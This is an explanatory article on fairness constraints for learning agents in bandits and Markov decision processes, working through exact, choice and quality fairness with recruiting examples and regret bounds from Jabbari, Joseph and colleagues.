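# Choice fairness and quality fairness for agents that learn in Markov decision processes

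## What does an agent learn in a Markov decision process, and when does it favour an action?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. While it is still learning, the agent can pass over good candidates just because it has too little data about them. Choice fairness and quality fairness limit when the agent may favour one action over another during this period. *Fair Learning in Markovian Environments* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) proposed both limits, under the names approximate-choice fairness and approximate-action fairness. The paper's setting is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent whose choices alter its surroundings.

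### A firm that recruits every year

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions it can take. Each action in each state brings a reward, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. Under the Markov assumption, the outcome of an action depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023, *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*).

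Suppose a firm recruits a class of trainees every year, either from a well-known university or from a technical college. The reward is the share of the class that does well. University graduates always yield a reward of 0.6. The college starts out weak at preparing students for this work, and its graduates yield 0.4. Recruiting there gives the college a reason to change its courses, so from the next year it is strong and its graduates yield 0.9, as long as the firm keeps recruiting there. If the firm skips a year, the college becomes weak again. The process therefore has two states (weak college, strong college) and two actions, and each year's action determines the next year's state.

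Jabbari and colleagues intend their model for cases of this kind. Actions represent decisions about people, such as whom to admit to a college or lend to. Rewards represent short-term payoffs, such as the graduation rate of the admitted class. States represent background conditions that those decisions change over time, such as home ownership in different populations. The paper attaches rewards to states rather than to actions, as Kearns and Singh (2002) had done in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* purely for technical simplicity.

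### What an action is worth in the long run

A policy gives a probability to each action in each state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually by discounting the later ones. With a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, a reward t years away is multiplied by γᵗ. Since no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ).

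The same quantity, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the time a reward takes to lose half its weight. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 years and the halving takes between six and seven years; at γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 years and the halving takes 69. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), more intuitively describes the effective horizon as the average length of a process that continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops.

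The effective horizon is only a rough guide because it omits a logarithmic factor. For the rewards it ignores to be worth less than ε in total, the agent must look ahead log(ε(1−γ))/log γ steps, which Jabbari and colleagues call the horizon time. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 44 years, more than four times the effective horizon.

The long-term value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. This is the "quality" in quality fairness. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the value into what the action brings now and what the agent can make of the state it lands in:

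Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, E is the expectation over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Let the firm recruit only twice, with γ = 0.9 and a weak college to begin with. In the second year there is no future to consider, so the firm does best to take the university's 0.6 if the college is weak and the college's 0.9 if it is strong. Working backwards to the first year:

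Q*(weak, university) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14

Q*(weak, college) = 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.21

The college has the lower immediate reward and the higher long-term value. The same holds if the firm goes on recruiting for ever:

| State of the college | Firm recruits from | Reward this year | College next year | Q*, two years | Q*, no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | university | 0.6 | weak | 1.14 | 8.25 |
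| weak | college | 0.4 | strong | 1.21 | 8.50 |
| strong | university | 0.6 | weak | 1.14 | 8.25 |
| strong | college | 0.9 | strong | 1.71 | 9.00 |

The 8.25 in the top row is the value of choosing the university once and behaving optimally from the next year on. A firm that chose the university every year would collect only 0.6/(1−0.9) = 6. A worse action can therefore have a Q* only slightly below that of the best action (0.25 lower here), even though repeating it for ever would lose ten times as much reward.

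### Learning from a history

All of this arithmetic requires knowing the numbers in the table. An agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can compute Q* directly, which researchers call planning. Reinforcement learning is for an agent that doesn't know some of these numbers and has to estimate them from experience.

Which action is better can depend on the missing numbers. Real colleges do not improve predictably, so suppose that recruitment makes the weak college strong only with probability p. In the two-year problem, the college's long-term value becomes 0.94 + 0.27p, which exceeds the university's 1.14 only if p is above about 0.74. The college is therefore the better choice at p = 0.8, where its value is 1.156, but not at p = 0.7, where it is 1.129. After 25 attempts, the standard error of an estimate of p in this range is still between 0.08 and 0.09, almost as large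 as the 0.1 difference between these two values of p, so the firm often cannot tell which pool it should prefer.

The agent learns from its history, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards it has observed so far. A learning algorithm takes the current state and the history and returns a probability for each action. Jabbari and colleagues write L(s, a, h) for the probability that the algorithm L chooses action a in state s after history h. A policy, as defined earlier, is the special case in which these probabilities don't depend on the history.

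An agent *favours* action a over action a′ when L(s, a, h) is greater than L(s, a′, h). This depends on the probabilities, not on which action the agent takes. A firm that chooses the university with probability 0.7 and the college with probability 0.3 favours the university, even in a year when it happens to choose the college. A firm that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin favours neither.

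The comparison also holds the history fixed, so an agent can favour an action at each step even if it chooses all actions equally often in the long run. A firm that strictly alternated between the two pools would recruit equally from both over the years, but each year it would favour one of them, choosing it with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

### Exploration and optimism

A learning agent can exploit what it knows by taking the action that currently seems best, or explore by trying another action to learn more. Kearns and Singh point out that an agent that explores too little may never arrive at the best behaviour, while one that explores too much takes too long to benefit from what it has learned. If the firm tries each pool once, sees 0.6 and 0.4, and then always picks the pool with the better average, it will never find out that the college has become strong.

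One remedy is to try neglected actions on purpose. When Kearns and Singh's algorithm E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") is in a state it does not yet have enough data on, it takes the action it has tried least often there. Another very common remedy is optimism, where the agent assumes that an action's uncertain value is at the high end of the range the data allow. The agent then either collects the high reward or soon has the data to correct its estimate. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave this idea its simplest form in *R-MAX*. Their agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum possible reward, acts optimally according to that model, and revises it as observations come in.

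Later algorithms reduce their optimism gradually. UCB-VI, which Chen and colleagues analyse in detail, adds a bonus to the estimated long-term value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. In its simpler version, the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

A simplified example, which ignores the future and sets the bonus to exactly 1/√N, shows the effect. After 100 classes from the university with an average of 0.6, and 4 from the college with an average of 0.4, the optimistic estimates are 0.7 and 0.9. The algorithm therefore picks the college with probability 1, which favours the pool with the worse record. If the college's average stays at 0.4, the firm will take eight more classes from it before its estimate drops below the university's.

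In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested an optimistic algorithm on recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm that was choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They treated the task as a contextual bandit, which is simpler than an MDP because the firm's choices do not change who applies later. Among applicants with the same predicted chance of being hired, their algorithm ranks highest the one whose prediction is least certain.

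Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 percent of the people the firm's recruiters interviewed. The share would have been 4.2 percent under a conventional algorithm that only exploits and 24.3 percent under the optimistic one. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 32 percent of the conventional algorithm's picks and 27 percent of the optimistic one's, compared with 10 percent of the recruiters' picks. These hiring rates are partly inferred, because nobody observes whether the firm would have hired an applicant it never interviewed.

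On this evidence, optimism can create opportunities for people about whom a firm has little data, with a slightly lower yield than pure exploitation. But it ranks applicants partly by how uncertain the firm is about them, so two applicants with equal prospects can get different treatment, and a weaker one can rank above a stronger one.

### How good, and how fast

Measuring how quickly an agent learns requires a standard for when it has learned enough. The discounted sum of the agent's own rewards is a poor standard because early rewards count the most, and the agent earns them when it knows the least. Kearns and Singh remark that a discounted learner cannot recover from its "youthful mistakes".

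Jabbari and colleagues therefore grade the states that the learner reaches. Let V*(s) be the long-term value of the best action in state s, and let μ* be the share of time that an optimal policy spends in each state in the long run. A learner is ε-optimal after a given number of steps if, from then on and with probability at least 1−δ,

(average of V* under μ*) − (average of V* over the states visited so far) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

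where δ is a small failure probability that the designer sets. The paper assumes that the long-run shares do not depend on where the process starts. (The firm's process meets this assumption if a strong college has a tiny chance each year of slipping back regardless, which hardly moves the numbers.) The factor 1/(1−γ) is there because a policy's average value in the long run equals its average reward per step divided by 1−γ. The allowance thus corresponds to 2ε of reward per step.

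This test is lenient because V* measures what the firm could still achieve from its current state, not what it does achieve. An optimal firm ends up with a strong college, where V* is 9. A firm that recruits from the university every year stays with a weak college, where V* is 8.5. The gap is 0.5 and the allowance is 20ε, so the second firm passes for any ε of 0.025 or more, although it earns 0.6 a year compared with the optimal firm's 0.9.

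Conversely, over a long enough run, any learner whose average reward comes within 2ε of the optimum will pass the test. A learner that fails it would therefore also fail a stricter test based on the rewards it earned, so using this test makes proofs that some class of learners is slow stronger and proofs that a learner succeeds weaker.

Learning speed depends on how the number of steps an agent needs grows with the size of the problem. Learning time is polynomial in the number of states n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ or faster. With 50 states, n³ is 125,000 steps, which take about a day and a half at one step a second. At the same rate, 2⁵⁰ steps would take about 36 million years.

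Learners that can explore freely can learn in polynomial time. Kearns and Singh proved this for E³, with a bound that is polynomial in the number of states, the effective horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ, and Brafman and Tennenholtz proved a polynomial bound for their simpler optimistic method. For tasks that restart every H steps, UCB-VI needs about SAH⁴/ε² samples according to Chen and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors and for small enough ε, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, so the data needed grows in proportion to the number of states.

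A learning time can be polynomial in one quantity and exponential in another, so it matters which quantity is in the exponent. If the time grows like 2 to the power of the effective horizon, that factor is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99, regardless of the number of states.

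## Where does the rule against favouring a worse option come from?

The rule that Jabbari and colleagues imposed on learning agents grew out of work on classification, the task of sorting people into outcomes such as "admit" and "reject". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. They wanted to protect individuals because statistical parity, a common group-level standard, does not. Statistical parity requires only that the people who receive an outcome have the same demographic make-up as the whole population, so a company can meet it while deliberately picking members of a minority whom it expects to do badly.

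### Treating similar people similarly

To make the idea precise, Dwork and colleagues assume a similarity metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand. The classifier M is randomised, so it gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are. When there are only two outcomes, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two probabilities of admission. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and a college admits one with probability 0.7, it must admit the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

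Dwork and colleagues call obtaining the metric d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the problem with a company that has three applicants for two jobs. Two of them each have a year of experience, but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's. Someone has to decide how far apart these two are, and whether either is closer to the third. For large populations, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), even writing down a suitable metric could be completely infeasible, and no method that only samples the metric can guarantee the condition for every pair.

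A similarity metric also doesn't determine who should get the better treatment. Given a metric of creditworthiness, an advertiser can comply whether it targets people with good credit or people with poor credit. A classifier that gives everyone the same probabilities complies with any metric. But Dwork and colleagues remark in a footnote that a credit score, which is a single number, looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. People can be ranked by quality, so a rule can protect a better candidate from losing out to a worse one.

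### Expected reward takes the place of the metric

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues wrote such a rule for bandit problems in *Fairness in Learning* (2016). In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of k options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. There is no changing state, so a choice doesn't affect which options are available later. In the classic version, each arm i has a fixed expected reward μᵢ that the learner doesn't know. A loan officer faces this problem after sorting applicants into k classes so that those within each class look identical on paper.

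In the contextual version, each arm represents a population, and in every round the learner sees information about one individual from each population before choosing. The expected reward is an unknown function of that information, and the function can differ between populations. Joseph and colleagues give the example of a college where test scores predict success less well for wealthy applicants, who can hire tutors.

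Write pᵢ for the probability that the learner chooses arm i in the current round. The learner is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1−δ over its history, in every round and for every pair of arms i and j,

pᵢ > pⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ

The learner may favour one arm over another only if the first has a higher true expected reward. It must choose equally good arms with equal probability. A learner that favours an arm based on little evidence risks breaking this rule, because its estimates may be wrong.

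Expected reward replaces the similarity metric, and no regulator has to design it. Whether reward should count as merit is a separate question. Joseph and colleagues point out that a weaker rule, which only requires equal probabilities for equally good arms, would be a special case of Dwork and colleagues' proposal. All their results also hold for the weaker rule, including those on how slow fair learning has to be.

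In Dwork and colleagues' framework, fairness makes the decision-maker do worse only where it conflicts with what the decision-maker wants. A lender that knows which arm is best faces no such conflict, since always choosing that arm, and splitting ties evenly, satisfies the rule perfectly. The main conceptual finding of Joseph and colleagues is that the rule makes the lender do worse while it is still learning, because it restricts how the lender can find out which arm is best.

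### Chains of overlapping intervals

An optimistic learner of the kind described earlier picks the arm whose reward could plausibly be highest. FairBandits, the algorithm of Joseph and colleagues, uses the same confidence intervals differently:

1. For each arm, compute the average reward so far and a confidence interval around it. After n tries of an arm by round t, the interval extends by √( ln((π(t+1))²/3δ) / 2n ) on each side, where π is the usual constant.
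2. Link every two arms whose intervals overlap. Two arms are *chained* if a series of links connects them, even if their own intervals don't overlap.
3. Find the arm whose interval reaches highest. Keep the arms chained to it and drop all others permanently.
4. Choose among the remaining arms with equal probability, observe the reward, and start again.

Suppose a firm fills one post per round from pool A, B or C, whose recruits succeed 80, 70 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. The firm sets δ at 0.05. For simplicity, assume that the observed averages equal these rates and that the pools still in use supply equal numbers of recruits.

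| Round | Interval for A | Interval for B | Interval for C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5,000 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.63 to 0.77 | dropped | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 12,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | dropped | dropped | 1, 0, 0 |

By round 1,500 the data show that A is better than C, but the firm still has to choose them equally often. A and B might be equally good, so they need equal probabilities, and the same is true of B and C, so A and C must have equal probabilities too. Pool C drops out at about round 3,030, when its interval no longer touches B's, and B drops out at about round 10,060.

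FairBandits is fair because, with probability at least 1−δ, every interval contains its arm's true expected reward in every round. In that case, a dropped arm is worse than every arm in the chain. The learner chooses the arms in the chain with equal probability, so it never favours a worse arm.

Researchers measure the reward lost to caution as regret, which is the expected reward of always choosing the best arm minus the expected reward of the learner's choices. The firm in the example loses about 0.13 successful recruits per round while it uses all three pools and 0.05 while it uses two. By the time it settles on A, its regret is about 760.

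### What fairness costs in a bandit problem

For δ below 1/√T, Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of FairBandits over T rounds is at most of order

√( k³ T ln(Tk/δ) )

The k³ comes from the chains. After t rounds, each remaining arm has been tried about t/k times, so its interval is about √(k/t) wide. A chain can run through all k arms, so the worst arm in it may trail the best by k such widths, which is √(k³/t). Ignoring logarithms, this gap becomes small only when t is well above k³. Without the fairness rule, a learner can start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k. With 100 arms, ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner needs a million rounds with the rule and a hundred without it.

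No fair algorithm can avoid this. Joseph and colleagues construct a family of problems in which arm i has an expected reward of either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i+1)/(3k), with equal chances. Any two neighbouring arms therefore have a one-in-four chance of having the same expected reward. Until the data make equality very unlikely for some neighbouring pair, a fair learner has to give both arms in every neighbouring pair the same probability, which means choosing uniformly among all k arms.

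An arm's two possible values differ by only 1/(3k), so telling them apart takes on the order of k² ln(1/δ) tries. Under uniform choice each arm gets one try in every k rounds, so the learner needs about k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. Until then, its average reward is about 1/2 per round, while the best arm's is at least 2/3.

This is a worst case. The chain would break early for a lender with a few clearly different classes of applicants, but a lender that grades applicants finely creates the many closely spaced classes that make fair learning slow.

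### Learners that can say "I don't know"

In contextual problems, how much reward a learner loses by being fair depends on the kind of function that maps an applicant's features to expected reward. Joseph and colleagues show that this loss is closely tied to an existing model, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time and must either predict each example's value to within ε or output "I don't know". When it outputs "I don't know", it receives a possibly noisy observation of the value. Its KWIK bound is the largest number of times it may output "I don't know".

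Anyone with a good KWIK learner can build a fair bandit algorithm by running a copy of the learner for each arm. If any copy outputs "I don't know", the algorithm chooses among all arms with equal probability. Otherwise, it puts an interval of ±ε around each prediction and chooses with equal probability among the arms in the top chain.

The construction also works in reverse. The experimenter offers a fair bandit algorithm two arms. One pays the unknown value, and the experimenter can set the other to pay 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. A fair algorithm favours an arm only when it is better, so the setting at which its preference switches approximates the unknown value. If the algorithm gives both arms equal probability at two or more settings, the answer is "I don't know". Equal probabilities lose reward in at least one of those settings, so an algorithm with low regret cannot produce this answer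 often.

Results about KWIK learning therefore carry over to fair learning. If the reward is a linear function of d features, fair learning is feasible, and the main term of the regret bound is T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5), up to logarithms. Fair learning is much harder if the reward is a conjunction of yes-or-no conditions. For example, an applicant might repay a loan exactly when they have a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default.

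An unconstrained learner handles conjunctions easily. It can start by treating every feature as necessary and drop one whenever someone without it repays, which keeps regret within order k²d. Along the way it unfairly passes over good applicants who lack a feature that turns out not to matter. A fair learner can't do this, and Joseph and colleagues prove that it may lose a constant amount per round for a number of rounds exponential in d (with 30 features, 2ᵈ is about a billion).

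### Larger choices and applicants who never appear

The 2016 model assumed k known groups, exactly one applicant from each group per round, and exactly one selection. A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), removed these assumptions for linear rewards. Up to k applicants may arrive, from any groups, and the learner may select one, several or all of the qualified ones. The follow-up calls its rule "weakly meritocratic" because a learner must never favour a worse applicant but need not favour a better one.

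The guarantees also improved. When the learner selects one applicant per round, regret is of order dk√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the original setting, where each group has its own linear function, the new bound is dk²√T. It becomes informative after about d²k⁴ rounds, compared with d³k⁶ for the earlier bound. With ten features and ten groups, that is about a million rounds instead of a billion.

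The learner may also face infinitely many options, such as every way of dividing a recruiting budget. If the reward is linear and the options form a shape with corners, the best option is a corner. The algorithm in the follow-up compares the two corners with the highest estimates. If their intervals don't overlap, it chooses the better corner. Otherwise, it picks at random from the whole shape. Its regret grows with log T divided by the square of the gap between the best and second-best corners. Joseph and colleagues also prove a lower bound of about 1 divided by the gap, so some dependence on the gap is unavoidable.

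Fair learning fails completely when the options form a circle, which has no corners. Every point has neighbours so close that the learner cannot rank them with any finite amount of data, and these unresolved comparisons link all the points on the circle. The learner therefore has to choose uniformly among them for ever, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

More recently, *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) strengthened the rule in a different way. It studies a fixed set of arms whose rewards depend on a shared context, as when a video platform decides which creator to show to a particular user. Uniform fairness requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner is never more likely to choose a worse arm than a better one, in any round and for any possible context, including contexts that never come up. A rule that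 covered only the contexts that came up could miss unfair treatment in rare ones.

Even so, fairness adds little regret. For linear rewards, Zhang and Wang give an algorithm that violates uniform fairness with probability at most 1/T and has regret of order log² T. Without fairness, the best possible order is log T. They also prove that no algorithm with a failure probability of order 1/T can have regret of a lower order than log² T. Fairness therefore multiplies the best possible regret by a factor of order log T, which is about 14 over a million rounds, leaving aside constants.

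For reward functions that are smooth but not linear, their algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret. With more than two arms, an ordinary learner can discard an arm as soon as it is clearly not the best, but a fair learner must wait until the arm is also clearly worse than every arm it keeps. With two arms these requirements are the same, and an existing algorithm that was not designed for fairness already satisfies the rule.

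These results are compatible with the exponential learning time for conjunctions because the assumptions differ. Joseph and colleagues let an adversary pick the contexts, so informative applicants may never appear when the learner needs them. In Zhang and Wang's linear model, contexts arrive at random, near-ties between arms are rare, and every arm is clearly the best for some fixed share of contexts. Fairness sacrifices little reward when the learner receives the evidence needed to rank the options without having to seek it. Fairness also depends on reliable feedback, since Zhang and Wang show that altering a very small amount of it can make a fair algorithm favour worse arms while hardly changing its total reward.

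### From immediate to long-term reward

None of these learners' decisions change the environment. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), uses this point to distinguish the 2016 bandit work, which defines fairness by one-step rewards, from its extension by Jabbari and colleagues to MDPs, where decisions do change the environment.

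The most direct translation would call an action better if its expected immediate reward is higher. Jabbari and colleagues reject this because it would rule out any policy that gives up reward now for more reward later. In the earlier example of the firm that recruits from a university or a technical college, the college's graduates yield 0.4 while the college is weak, and the university's yield 0.6. A rule based on immediate reward would then forbid the firm to choose the college with a probability above 1/2. The optimal policy chooses the college every time, so it would be unfair under this rule.

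With this cap, the firm's best policy is to toss a coin each year until the college becomes strong and then stay with it. The long-term value of starting with a weak college falls from 8.50 to 8.27. The loss is small only because one year of recruiting is enough to improve the college. If it took ten consecutive years, any given run of ten tosses would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. The firm would face this delay even if it knew everything about both pools, so the delay is caused by the measure of quality, not by learning.

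Jabbari and colleagues therefore use the long-term value Q*. A learning algorithm L satisfies exact fairness if, for every δ > 0, every MDP, every round, every state s and every pair of actions a and a′,

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) implies L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

with probability at least 1−δ over the history h. In the example, Q* is 8.50 for the weak college and 8.25 for the university. A fair firm must now choose the college with a probability of at least 1/2, the opposite of what the immediate-reward rule demands.

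The definition covers every MDP because the learner doesn't know which one it is in. A firm that favours the college on a hunch breaks the rule even if the hunch is right, because the university is better in other MDPs that the firm can't yet rule out. When the learner can't yet rank any action above another, it has to choose uniformly among them.

Q* also assumes that the agent behaves optimally from the next step on, which a real learner may not do. If the firm recruits from the weak college once and then returns to the university for good, it collects 0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8, less than the 6 it would collect by choosing the university every year. The college is still the better choice under exact fairness, because its Q* value is what the firm would collect if it acted optimally after choosing the college.

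Judging choices by their long-term value also allows a limited kind of affirmative action. In the 2016 draft of their paper, Jabbari and colleagues note that a fair algorithm may favour a group in the short term where doing so raises long-term reward. Recruiting from the weak college is an example, because the firm accepts 0.2 less this year in return for a stronger college later. But whether the firm may do this depends on how likely recruitment is to improve the college and on the discount factor. If the firm recruits indefinitely and the improvement is certain, the weak college is the better choice only if γ is above 0.4, so a very impatient firm could not favour it.

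Exact fairness, like the bandit rule, is weakly meritocratic. An algorithm that always chooses uniformly at random satisfies it in every MDP. So does one that favours group A whenever A is better and tosses a coin whenever group B is better, which Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". They present the rule as a minimum requirement for fair algorithms. Their negative results therefore also apply to any stricter rule, while their positive results may not.

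### Why the rule applies while the agent is still learning

A fairness rule that applied only to the final policy would be much easier to satisfy. Every MDP has an optimal policy that splits ties evenly, and such a policy satisfies exact fairness. An agent could explore without restriction, work out this policy, and follow it from then on. The rule would add almost nothing to the ordinary task of learning to act well.

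Jabbari and colleagues object that choices made during learning affect real people. An applicant the firm rejects while experimenting has lost the job, however well the firm treats later applicants. If learning takes a long time or never stops, as in a firm that keeps adjusting to new data, it may affect most applicants.

Allowing a small share of unfair decisions would not solve the problem either. Jabbari and colleagues see no way to do it without permitting discrimination against a correspondingly small population. An algorithm that may be unfair in 1 percent of its decisions could make all of those unfair decisions about a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants. Joseph and colleagues also observe in their follow-up that a good optimistic learner treats people unfairly in an ever smaller fraction of rounds, but the total number of people it has mistreated can still become large. If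 the number of unfair rounds after T rounds were √T, for instance, it would rise from 100 in the first 10,000 rounds (1 percent) to 1,000 in the first million (0.1 percent).

Jabbari and colleagues therefore still apply the rule to every decision but raise the threshold for a violation, either in the probabilities (choice fairness, which their paper calls approximate-choice fairness) or in the long-term values (quality fairness, which their paper calls approximate-action fairness).

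## What do choice fairness and quality fairness each permit, and how does Δ change it?

Under exact fairness, an action whose long-term value is at least as high as another's must be at least as likely to be chosen. Choice fairness adds a tolerance Δ to the probabilities in this rule, and quality fairness adds a tolerance to the long-term values.

### The two definitions

A learning algorithm L satisfies choice fairness with tolerance Δ if, for every δ > 0, every MDP, every round, every state s and every pair of actions a and a′,

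Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) implies L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h) − Δ

with probability at least 1−δ over the history h. When a is at least as good as a′, the agent may still favour a′, but the probability of a′ may exceed that of a by at most Δ.

L satisfies quality fairness with tolerance Δ if, again for every δ > 0, every MDP, every round, every state s and every pair of actions a and a′,

Q*(s, a) > Q*(s, a′) + Δ implies L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

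with probability at least 1−δ over h. When a is better than a′ by more than Δ, the agent must not favour a′ at all. When their values are within Δ of each other, this pair puts no limit on the agent.

It is often easier to read the rules backwards and ask what has to be true before the agent may lean towards a′:

| Rule | What the agent may do | Only if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | make a′ more likely than a | a′ has the higher long-term value |
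| Choice fairness | make a′ more likely than a by more than Δ | a′ has the higher long-term value |
| Quality fairness | make a′ more likely than a | the long-term value of a′ is at most Δ below that of a |

With Δ = 0, choice fairness is the same as exact fairness. Quality fairness with Δ = 0 is slightly weaker, because it restricts the agent only when one action is strictly better than another. If two actions are equally good, the agent may always choose one and never the other, whereas exact fairness requires it to choose them with equal probability.

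Jabbari and colleagues describe choice fairness as relaxing "the probabilistic requirement" and quality fairness as relaxing "the quality requirement". They write α for both tolerances, although it is a probability in choice fairness and an amount of reward in quality fairness. Reuel and Ma (2024) mix up the two rules in their survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. They attribute the faster learning under quality fairness to a further relaxation of the probabilistic requirement, but quality fairness relaxes the quality requirement. Their survey also covers an "α-fair utility" from computer networking, which is unrelated to either rule.

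The algorithm must keep its guarantee for whatever values of δ and Δ the designer supplies. The rules apply in every round and every state, so an agent cannot make up for favouring a bad action in one round by favouring a good one in a later round or in another state.

The phrase "with probability at least 1−δ over the history" has two readings. If the guarantee applied to each round separately, an agent with δ = 0.01 could break the rule in about ten of every thousand rounds. The informal definition in the 2016 draft by Jabbari and colleagues uses a stricter reading, in which one guarantee covers all rounds, states and actions, so the agent has at least a 99 percent chance of never breaking the rule. On either reading, δ limits only how often the guarantee fails. When it fails, the agent may favour any action by any amount.

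### Five policies for three actions

Suppose an agent can choose action A, B or C in some state, with long-term values of 10.0, 9.9 and 7.0. Let Δ be 0.2 under both rules, which means 20 percentage points under choice fairness and 0.2 units of discounted reward under quality fairness. The last column of the table gives the average long-term value of the action chosen.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Choice fairness | Quality fairness | Average Q* |
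|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | fails | passes | 9.90 |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | passes | fails | 8.63 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | passes | passes | 8.97 |
| 1, 0, 0 | passes | passes | 10.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | fails | 7.00 |

The policy that always chooses B fails choice fairness because A is better than B, yet B's probability is higher by 1, which is five times the tolerance. The policy passes quality fairness because A and B differ in quality by only 0.1, so the agent may divide its probability between them in any way. Both are far better than C, so neither may be less likely than C, and this policy meets that requirement.

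The policy (0.30, 0.25, 0.45) gives the highest probability to C, which is the worst action by a wide margin. C's probability exceeds A's by 0.15 and B's by exactly 0.20, so choice fairness allows the policy. Quality fairness forbids it because C is more likely than A despite being 3.0 worse.

Neither relaxation therefore implies the other, though exact fairness implies both. Jabbari and colleagues call quality fairness "a weaker constraint", which is true relative to exact fairness but not to choice fairness.

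Suppose A, B and C are pools of job applicants. Choice fairness stops the firm from excluding A in favour of B, which is almost as good. Quality fairness would let the firm ignore A forever, but stops it from favouring C, which is much weaker, over A or B. Always choosing B, which quality fairness permits, gives up 0.1 of long-term value per choice. The policy that favours C, which choice fairness permits, gives up about 1.4, more than the firm would lose by picking a pool at random.

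Jabbari and colleagues point out a benefit of leaving close decisions open. A college choosing between two applicants who look equally qualified can consider diversity without violating quality fairness. But quality fairness doesn't restrict the college's reasons, so the college could also prefer the applicant from the group it already admits most often.

### When the agent knows the values

Jabbari and colleagues prove five observations about policies in an MDP whose long-term values are known. Three concern the two simplest policies, optimal play and uniform play.

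*Some optimal policy is exactly fair.* One example is a policy that chooses uniformly at random among the best actions in each state.

*Every optimal policy is quality fair.* A policy breaks the rule only if it favours some action a′ over an action that is better by more than Δ. A favoured action has a probability above zero, but an optimal policy gives zero probability to any action that is not among the best. Jabbari and colleagues state the result for all optimal policies, though their written proof covers only deterministic ones, which take a single action in each state. The argument here also works for policies that randomise.

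*Uniform play is fair.* Since it satisfies exact fairness in every MDP, it also satisfies both relaxations.

Not every optimal policy satisfies choice fairness. Suppose two actions are both worth 10.0 and the agent always takes the first. This is optimal, and ordinary planning software does the same because it breaks ties by an arbitrary convention. But each action is at least as good as the other, so choice fairness requires their probabilities to differ by at most Δ. Here they differ by 1, which violates choice fairness for any Δ below 1. If Δ = 0.2 and the agent takes no other actions, each of the two needs a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

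Splitting evenly between tied actions does not reduce the agent's expected return, so an agent that knows Q* can be both optimal and exactly fair. Fairness and optimality conflict only while the agent is learning, when it has to satisfy the fairness rule in every MDP that is still plausible given its data.

As long as a learner cannot tell which of two actions is better, exact fairness requires it to choose them with equal probability, and choice fairness requires the two probabilities to be within Δ of each other. If the actions are equally good, no amount of data will show that one is better, so the learner has to stay within those limits forever.

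Under quality fairness, the learner only needs to be confident that the action it favours is at most Δ worse than any action it makes less likely. If it has estimated every action's long-term value to within Δ/2, it may always take the action with the highest estimate. That action's true value is at most Δ/2 below its estimate, and any other action's true value is at most Δ/2 above an estimate that is no higher, so the chosen action is at most Δ worse.

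With Δ = 0.2, for example, estimates with an error of at most 0.1 are good enough, even if the two best actions differ by only 0.001. Under exact fairness, the learner would have to detect that difference before it could favour either action.

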